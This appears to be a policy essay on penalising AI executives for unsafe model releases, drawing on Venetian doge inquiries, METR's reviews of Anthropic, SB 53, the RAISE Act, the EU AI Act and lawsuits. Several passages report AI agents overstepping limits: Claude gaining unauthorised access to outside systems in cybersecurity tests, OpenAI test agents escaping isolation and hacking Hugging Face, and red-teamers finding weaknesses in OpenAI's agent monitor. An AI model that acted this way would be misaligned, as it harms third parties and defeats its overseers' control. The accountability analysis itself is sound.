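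Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for this work itself and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include not depending on Anthropic financially. Accenture can survive losing one client, but a team set up for this contract might find it harder to be blunt. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

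### What Anthropic changed afterwards

METR's clearest influence was on Anthropic's reports. It reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. It also expected Anthropic to revise the February report on automated research. Both sides had revised their drafts during the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such revisions improve the public record but can hide the original mistake. METR partly avoided this in 2026 by publishing its reviews of the earlier versions too.

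Preparing material for METR also led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed, without METR having to accuse anyone. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling the material for METR, staff found a fourth case in transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

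On 10 November, five days after METR questioned whether the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic amended its stock-market filing to say that it had now met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests METR's findings played a part, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion.

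Other changes had different or unclear causes. The security measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed the hacking incidents. The August risk report lists new rules on redaction and governance and a revised threshold for automated research, but it is unclear whether METR's criticism in May prompted any of them. Anthropic is not known to have delayed a release or cut anyone's pay because of a METR review.

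### Reviews at other developers

Google, Meta and OpenAI have accepted a similar review on a smaller scale. They joined Anthropic in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start operating outside their developers' control. The companies had no right to approve publication, which was better than the arrangement for the October review, where Anthropic had a veto. But METR did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

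In October 2026 METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. METR has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4. It published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch.

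No other developer is known to have allowed an inquiry like the eleven-week one at Anthropic. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but not how its developer decided to release it. Companies that signed a White House accord in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about both the science of such evaluations and the evaluators' independence.

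### How much publicity can do

In the deterrence condition, METR's financial penalty S is zero. An unfavourable review can still hurt executives if customers, employees, investors or officials act on it. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in November, so an outside finding that it had understated an important trend was probably more awkward then than it would have been a year earlier. The same finding might matter much less to a company with loyal customers and no share sale planned.

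Publicity also works best when a reviewer can point to a clear failure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that AI companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute. She added that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. METR could therefore show much more easily that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer than that a release was unsafe. Its reviews also judge the company's arguments, not whether Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer personally took reasonable care. A board that wanted to recover pay would have to investigate that separately.

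The greatest weakness of voluntary access is that the developers with the most to hide can refuse it. Those that grant it can later withdraw it, which gives a reviewer a reason to be gentle. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic suggests that it has not held back much, but it acknowledged after its first review that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted the redactions in November as necessary to get the report at all. He also urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version, which would give lawmakers the evidence without needing the company's consent.

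## Who can be penalised today for an unsafe AI release

METR can only criticise a developer. Governments, victims and shareholders can sue, but the laws written for frontier AI penalise companies, not the people who run them. Executives risk their own money mainly under older laws on negligence, consumer protection and directors' duties, and even then the company or an insurer often pays.

### Laws written for frontier AI

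California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must not mislead the public about whether it is following its framework.

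The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so it would not cover the kind of harm that the families suing over GPT-4o allege.

SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding, much as the promissione ducale bound a doge, but the company writes the promises and can rewrite them. A developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently drop a test the framework required, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. The act is stricter about records. A developer that redacts a required document must keep the redacted information for five years, so a later investigator could still find it.

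Safety staff can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, but only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalties in SB 53. The act sets no penalty for an executive. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill had set it at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The act treats a developer as large only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, so even the smallest of these companies took in $1 million in less than 18 hours on average.

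New York's RAISE Act will not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law.

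New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says the attorney general will share enforcement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

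The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model.

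A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risks at each level of the company, which is a weaker version of the statements of responsibilities that British banks file. The code also encourages companies to set incentives against excessive risk-taking, but it does not require them to tie anyone's bonus to safety.

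| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can penalise a release from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Main duty | Follow own framework and publish risk summaries | Similar to California's | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
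| Who pays | The developer | The developer | The company providing the model |

### Older laws that can reach further

California's biggest case against an AI developer so far relies on much older law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

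OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable", according to Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

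The new AI laws may not have required OpenAI to report the hack. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena that reached roughly that conclusion. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The agents were also part of an internal test, so a review limited to release decisions would not have covered the incident.

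The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. But the court might instead count each misleading statement to the public. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under California's consumer laws because the courts counted each of its misleading communications about pelvic implants separately.

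Bonta did not sue any executives, but Florida sued Sam Altman along with five OpenAI companies on 1 June 2026. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case is the first government action against the company to name Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The ten counts include negligence, product liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. To win against Altman, Florida will probably have to prove what he did himself, which is also the difficulty in the GPT-4o suits.

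### What directors owe their shareholders

Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts set out the modern version of this duty in the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. An honest misjudgement does not breach this duty. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility.

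The most relevant example is Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and shareholders sued the directors. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no procedure for managers to report safety problems to it. In September 2021 a judge allowed the claims against the directors to proceed. Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

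The directors paid none of it themselves. Their insurers paid it to Boeing, because the suit concerned harm to the company and not to the passengers. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive at the time of the crashes, had left in December 2019 with about $62 million in pay and benefits.

SB 53 could make a similar case against an AI company's directors easier to win. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to take business risks, but not to let the company knowingly break the law. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so directors who knowingly allowed a release that skipped a test the framework requires would be letting the company break the law. The act also requires the company to set up an anonymous channel for safety staff and to share their warnings every quarter with officers and directors,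 except anyone accused in the warning. Directors would find it hard to argue that they had not been told.

But these suits depend on harm to the company. If a reckless release made money and mostly harmed strangers, shareholders would have little to sue over, unless fines and lawsuits later cost the company more than the release had earned.

### Why executives rarely pay

Delaware law allows a company to reimburse its directors and executives for damages, fines and settlements in suits brought by outsiders, provided they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. In a suit on the company's own behalf, it can generally cover only their legal costs, because otherwise it would be returning money they had just paid it. But it can buy insurance that covers the rest, as Boeing's insurance did.

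Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has finally ruled that it occurred, so defendants have a strong reason to settle first. In a search covering 1980 to 2005, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money.

Insurance makes the deterrence condition harder to meet by reducing the executive's expected penalty. In the earlier example of an executive with $50 million, insurance covering 90% of the loss would cut the expected penalty from $9.2 million to $0.9 million. The insurer could restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. But the company normally pays the premium, so a higher premium affects the executive only if the company passes it on.

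Insurance has gaps, however. Directors' policies commonly exclude claims for bodily injury, so they might not cover an executive sued by a family over a death, although another of the company's policies might. California also bars insurers from paying civil penalties in an Unfair Competition Law case brought by the attorney general. That rule would apply to the penalties Bonta is seeking, but it does not stop a company from paying its executives' penalties. British regulators, by contrast, have barred banks from paying their managers' fines.

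### Character.AI: when the company cannot pay

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The defendants included the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

The claims against Character.AI's founders concerned their decision to release chatbots to the public. Both had worked on chatbots at Google, which declined to release that work, and they left to found Character.AI in 2021. Shazeer later told an interviewer that large companies faced too much risk to their brands to launch anything fun. Garcia's lawyers argued that the founders had known about the dangers and chosen to release the technology anyway. A reading more sympathetic to the founders is that Google was worried about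 its reputation rather than the safety of teenagers.

The founders had already made much of their money by the time Garcia sued. In August 2024 Google hired them back and paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and buy out its shareholders. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars. In January 2026 the company, the founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are confidential, so it is unclear whether either founder paid anything himself.

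Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several, and the company might have failed without them.

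Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion. In December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for its platform, brand and AI models with a bid of just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. A judge has yet to approve either sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

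The two bids come to about $52 million, slightly more than the minimum the company owes. Legal fees and other bankruptcy costs come out of that first. Anyone harmed who has not yet settled would then have to compete with ordinary creditors for what remains. The chatbots can continue under a new owner, but these claimants probably could not pursue that owner for past harm, because the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

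Creditors could in theory try to recover money that shareholders received in 2024. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers only the previous two years, and the Google deal falls about ten weeks outside that period. State law usually allows four years. But creditors would have to show that the payout left the company unable to pay its debts or was meant to cheat them, and other rules protect many payments for shares. Garcia had not yet sued when Google made the deal. Clawing back salaries and bonuses would not have helped much either, because the founders' largest known gain came from selling their shares.

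### Four proposals

None of the current laws gives victims a special right to compensation for an AI catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill that would create one by making frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm counts if it reaches the threshold in one event or over any 12 months.

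The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to their customers. This ban targets agreements with other businesses and does not appear to stop a developer from indemnifying its own executives.

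The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, focuses more on prevention. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. If there was an imminent risk of catastrophe, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model for up to 45 days provisionally and then 90 days under a final order. A company that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

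Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft, and that it be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier. Under OpenAI's plan, a government centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline.

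Darryl Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, proposes making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe modelled the offence on a 2023 British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud.

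| | What triggers it | What the company faces | Could an executive be penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute bill | Catastrophic harm | Damages and civil penalties | Not under its main provisions |
| FRONTIER Act | A broken rule or order | Fines and suspension of a model | Possibly, for a wilful violation |
| Anthropic's framework | A failed government test | A blocked or reversed release | Not as outlined |
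| Slabe's offence | Serious harm without reasonable precautions | Conviction and court-ordered reform | No, it applies to companies |

### Objections and replies

Strict liability treats careful and careless developers alike once a catastrophe has happened. The Future of Life Institute replies that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence, and that the law already applies strict liability to blasting and storing explosives. Strict liability also makes a company consider whether to build a risky model at all, which Shavell noted a negligence rule may not do.

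A bigger problem is that the developer might be unable to pay. Character.AI's assets attracted bids of about $52 million, while the bill would cover property damage only if it reached $1 billion. If several developers helped to create a model, victims could collect the whole sum from the richest. But the main provisions do not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, so a company with few assets could still risk other people's lives.

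Slabe accepts strict liability for compensation but not for the criminal offence he proposes. He argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the moral force of a conviction and might discourage useful AI. The offence therefore allows a defence of reasonable precautions. This also gives a company with little money a reason to be careful, for the same reason that negligence can work where strict liability fails. Critics could object that the defence puts the burden of proof on the accused. Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence. Parliament rejected a similar argument when it dropped the reversed burden for senior bankers, though a company, unlike a banker, cannot go to prison.

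Requiring approval before release avoids the problem of a bankrupt defendant, but it requires tests that work. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. She also warns that OpenAI's plan could override state laws before the federal system meant to replace them is ready. The FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk because it would displace the main parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its supporters could answer that one national standard is easier to follow and that the Act's fines are much larger than California's.

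None of the four proposals is known to include recovery of executives' pay. American law has, however, punished executives personally without proof that they knew about a danger. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rat-contaminated food in one of its warehouses, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park was fined only $250, but in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an egg producer to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak, even though they had not admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated.

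Both cases rested on a federal food and drug law that makes it a crime to sell contaminated food. No equivalent law makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model, so prosecutors could not simply apply these precedents to AI executives. If Congress passed such a law, an executive could face a penalty that neither an insurer nor the company could take on for them.

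## Would the Venetian model work for AI release decisions?

The table compares the main cases on the six questions set out at the start.

| Case | Standard | Reviewer | Trigger | Who paid | Delay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo Loredan, Venice | Oath of office | Elected inquisitors | His death | Heirs | Probably several years | 9,500 ducats |
| Kenneth Lay, Enron | Criminal law | Judge and jury | Company's collapse | Estate, if anyone | Over four years to the verdict | Conviction cancelled; civil claim for $12.7 million |
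| Jeffry Picower | Withdrawals above deposits | Trustee and prosecutors | Collapse of Madoff's scheme | Estate | Up to three decades | $7.2 billion returned, no fine |
| John Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, Wells Fargo | Bank's pay terms, then banking law | Directors, then regulators | Public scandal | The executives | Three to ten years | Almost $90 million each |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | Duty to take reasonable steps | Regulator | Failed launch | Abarca | Almost five years | £81,620 |
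| GPT-4o launch, OpenAI | Negligence and product law | Courts | A user's death | Undecided | Two and a half years so far | None so far |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Quality of the evidence | METR, by permission | Publication of a report | Nobody | About three months | Criticism |

The Venetian inquiry began automatically and could end in an order to pay money. No modern case in the table has both features. METR's reviews do not depend on a disaster, but they cost executives nothing. The other cases could cost a great deal, but they began only after something had gone badly wrong.

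### Who writes the rules

A doge could not change his own oath. The correctors rewrote it while the office was vacant, and according to Da Mosto, the rules barred a doge from trying to increase his powers.

AI companies write their own safety frameworks, so the people who decide on releases help write the standard for judging their decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the company's trust. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, an internal governance board proposed changes and senior executives approved them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed each change and made a recommendation, which then went through the company's usual decision process.

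The correctors were not true outsiders either, since they were nobles and one of them might become doge. AI also changes faster than a doge's duties did, so a framework that couldn't be changed for years would soon be useless. The more serious difference is that the oath normally stayed the same for a whole reign, whereas a developer can relax its framework just before a release. A reviewer could address this by applying the framework as it stood 90 days before the release and asking the developer to justify anything it had relaxed since.

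### Rules and judgement

Whether a councillor was in the room when the doge opened a letter is a question of fact. Deciding if a model is safe enough to release requires judgement under uncertainty, and a good judgement can turn out badly.

The contrast is not complete, because Da Mosto also lists a much vaguer duty, to make sure that the administration ran properly, and an inquisitor could have faulted almost any doge on that. But the only surviving grounds for a fine, in Loredan's case, were business dealings and favours for relatives.

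Safety frameworks also mix definite rules with vague ones. According to METR, Anthropic's policy at the time required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or after six months' worth of further tuning. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised to add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50% on a particular coding benchmark. A reviewer could check either promise from the records. OpenAI, by contrast, promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and Google DeepMind could release a model if it assessed its own security as adequate. A reviewer could confirm that the company made such an assessment, but would have no fixed standard for calling it wrong.

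In its policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company had followed its own procedures, regardless of whether the results were good. This is close to what the inquisitors did, except that they could also fine the doge's heirs.

### Shared decisions

A release involves engineers, testers, lawyers and several layers of management, so it may seem unfair to hold one person responsible. The doge was in much the same position, because laws and state letters went out in his name but he could do very little without his councillors. The oath dealt with this by giving him duties of his own, such as refusing gifts. He alone was responsible for keeping those duties, while many people shared the blame if the Senate lost a war.

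British bank regulators did something similar when they made Abarca personally responsible for supervising a supplier. So if someone assigns the duties beforehand, diffuse responsibility does not make an AI company different from Venice.

Some developers have partly specified who decides on a release. According to METR's comparison, Cohere's chief executive delegated to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product was ready, and at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee decided. A reviewer at either company would know whose decision to examine first. Meta left the decision to "a leadership team". Microsoft gave it to executive officers "or their delegates", so an executive could pass the signature, and the risk of a penalty, to someone junior.

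### Getting the papers and the money

The inquisitors had the power of a state behind them. A modern government could also use subpoenas and courts to compel documents and payment if it passed a law that made executives liable. A company acting alone has only its contracts, and its directors must be willing to enforce them.

Reviewing a leader's decisions may be hard while that leader still runs the company, a problem Venice avoided by waiting until the doge was dead. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

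A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, which should make the board more independent, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Directors who wanted to cancel a founder's shares would have to consider whether the staff would side with the founder, who had probably helped make many of them rich. A contract that let outside arbitrators decide would depend less on the directors' courage, though the directors would have to agree to it first.

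### When money is a weak threat

An AI founder's annual pay is tiny compared with what the founder owns. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei's 2025 pay was mostly in shares and options. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders held shares worth about $20 billion the day after its stock-market listing. The price fell that day from about $97 to $85, which cost each founder roughly $2.9 billion on paper. If a reviewer took back all of Amodei's 2025 pay, Amodei would lose less than 1% of what he lost on paper that day.

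Some technology executives are paid differently. Stanciuc noted that Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, received $627.5 million in 2025. A clawback could take far more from him than from Amodei, although Amodei's decisions about AI models probably matter more.

A later reviewer could already not recover some of the founders' wealth. Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the listing, for about $280 million. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that another 4.6 million shares linked to Amodei sit in charitable accounts called donor-advised funds. At $85 each, they are worth about $390 million. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them, so a company could not recover them from him. He presumably gave them away out of generosity, but they are as unavailable to a later reviewer as if he had hidden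 them.

If Amodei keeps the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, charities will receive four-fifths of any gain from a rushed release and bear four-fifths of the loss if a reviewer cancels his shares. However much he cares about the charities, his concern affects both sides of the deterrence condition equally, so it doesn't change whether he is deterred. The same was true of a doge's concern for his children when he broke his oath to enrich them. But reviewers might hesitate to cancel $1 billion of his shares, because that would take $800 million from charity and be harder to defend in public than fining a billionaire.

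Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI that could be withheld. In an interview published in October 2026, he said he regretted this because people found it hard to trust (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He added that there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", and spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world. He may be wrong about his own motives, but if he is right, he would fear losing the job much more than losing money, and a ban from release decisions would be a stronger penalty than a financial one.

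If a release bankrupts the developer, the shares it has held back from executives become worthless before anyone can cancel them, so a careful executive loses as much as a careless one. The company could hold part of the money in government bonds instead, but those would also be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to collect them.

### Judging with hindsight

Reviewers who know how a release turned out may judge it more harshly than they would have at the time. The classic demonstration is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), first published in 1975. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%.

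The same thing happened in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons. Naming an outcome raised its estimated likelihood by 10.8 percentage points on average, even though three-quarters of the outcomes he named were false. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. A reviewer of the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users might likewise give too much weight to the testers who said the model felt slightly off.

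In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. They still overestimated what they would have known. A reviewer deciding whether an executive took reasonable care also has to judge as if the result were unknown.

The size of the effect is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work. One, with 890 participants, reproduced the second experiment, and the other two failed.

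Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight in a negligence case. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could hire an operator to raise the bridge if the river threatened to flood in winter, but this would be expensive. Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether to hire the operator. Others heard it as a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire one, debris had caught under the bridge and a flood had damaged a bakery.

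According to Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the students in the planning hearing wanted to hire the operator, while 56.9% of those in the trial said the city should have done so. The study had 76 participants, and the percentages fit six students out of 25 and 29 out of 51, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. But The Jury Expert describes a study of a railway accident that found a similar gap. In that study, 33% of participants would have stopped the trains beforehand, while 67% called the company negligent after a toxic spill.

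Professional reviewers are unlikely to be immune. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes the same problem among judges.

Telling people about the bias may not be enough. In one version of the drawbridge trial, the judge warned the students about hindsight and asked them to consider other ways events could have gone, but this made no significant difference. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, was more hopeful about instructing jurors before they begin. Kamin and Rachlinski also discussed an earlier proposal to split a trial in two, so that jurors could decide whether the defendant had been careless before they learned what had happened. They thought this might be the only complete cure but very impractical, because jurors can infer from the existence of a trial that something went wrong.

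Reviewers should sometimes consider the outcome, however. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be real evidence of how good a decision was, and that courts have no consistent way of handling it. Suppose that half of all releases are careless, and that 8% of careless releases and 2% of careful ones lead to disaster. After a disaster, the chance that the release was careless rises from 50% to 80%. If nothing goes wrong, it falls only to about 48%. A disaster is therefore a good reason to look closely, but the absence of one is almost no evidence that the executive was careful. A system that investigates only disasters will miss most careless decisions.

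*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that anyone who causes an accident must have been careless. In the example above, that assumption would be wrong one time in five. A record of what the executive expected on the day of the release could help reviewers correct for hindsight bias. Outcome bias is harder to correct, because a reviewer can accept that a disaster looked unlikely and still feel that someone must have done something wrong.

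### Thin records and too much caution

An executive who knows that reviewers will read her files may write less down. To avoid a gap in the record like the one TSB's informal decision left, the person responsible for a required record should lose at least as much if it is missing as if it showed a failed test.

Records can also be too long. TSB's directors had a 972-page memo when they approved the launch. A manager can bury a warning on page 600 and later say that everyone had been told. A limit of perhaps 20 pages, with objections at the front, would make this harder.

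Staff who object need protection too. If everyone on a team loses shares after a bad review, a tester who writes down her doubts gives the reviewers evidence that could cost her money. The company could exempt people who objected in writing, but then cautious employees might object to every release. To discourage this, it could exempt only those who said what test or change would have satisfied them.

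A more basic objection is that these reviews could make executives too cautious. Delaying a useful model deprives people of its benefits, and some releases fix dangerous faults in the version people are already using. If reviewers are as harsh in hindsight as the students in the drawbridge trial, executives will hold back releases that were worth making. Nobody reviews a needless delay, so executives face pressure only to delay. That pressure may be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since most of the people at risk have no say in the decision. It is harder to justify for a small update that the company can withdraw in a day.

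Reviewers could reduce the problem by accepting any decision that a reasonable executive might have made, as the regulator did in Abarca's case. They could also examine a sample of delays. Urgent safety fixes could go out first and get a lighter review afterwards.

A review of releases might also lead executives worried about their shares to use powerful, risky models inside the company for months instead of releasing them. Internal use can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face hack showed, so the review would have to cover it when it is widespread.

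### One possible design

Suppose a developer chooses, or is required by law, to name one person before each release who has the power to stop the release and must sign the decision. If somebody overrules her, that person's name replaces hers.

On the day of the release she completes a short record. It lists the tests the framework required 90 days earlier, the results, any objections and her replies, and her estimates of how likely particular harms are. The company gives a copy to an outside body and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone changed a word. Much of this material should exist already. METR's comparison shows that OpenAI, for example, had promised to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning.

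The company also holds back $50 million of her shares for five years, and neither it nor an insurer may make up the loss if she forfeits them. She can still forfeit the shares after she leaves. If she dies, her heirs inherit them on the same terms, so nobody has to sue an estate or recover money that has already gone to a trust.

A year after every release, outside reviewers examine the decision, whether or not the model has caused harm. The company picks the reviewers by lottery from an approved list so that it can't choose friendly ones, much as Venice used lotteries in choosing the men who elected a doge. The first panel sees only the sealed record and decides whether the leader was at fault. A second panel, which knows what happened after the release, can reopen the case until the shares vest, but only if the record turns out to be false or incomplete.

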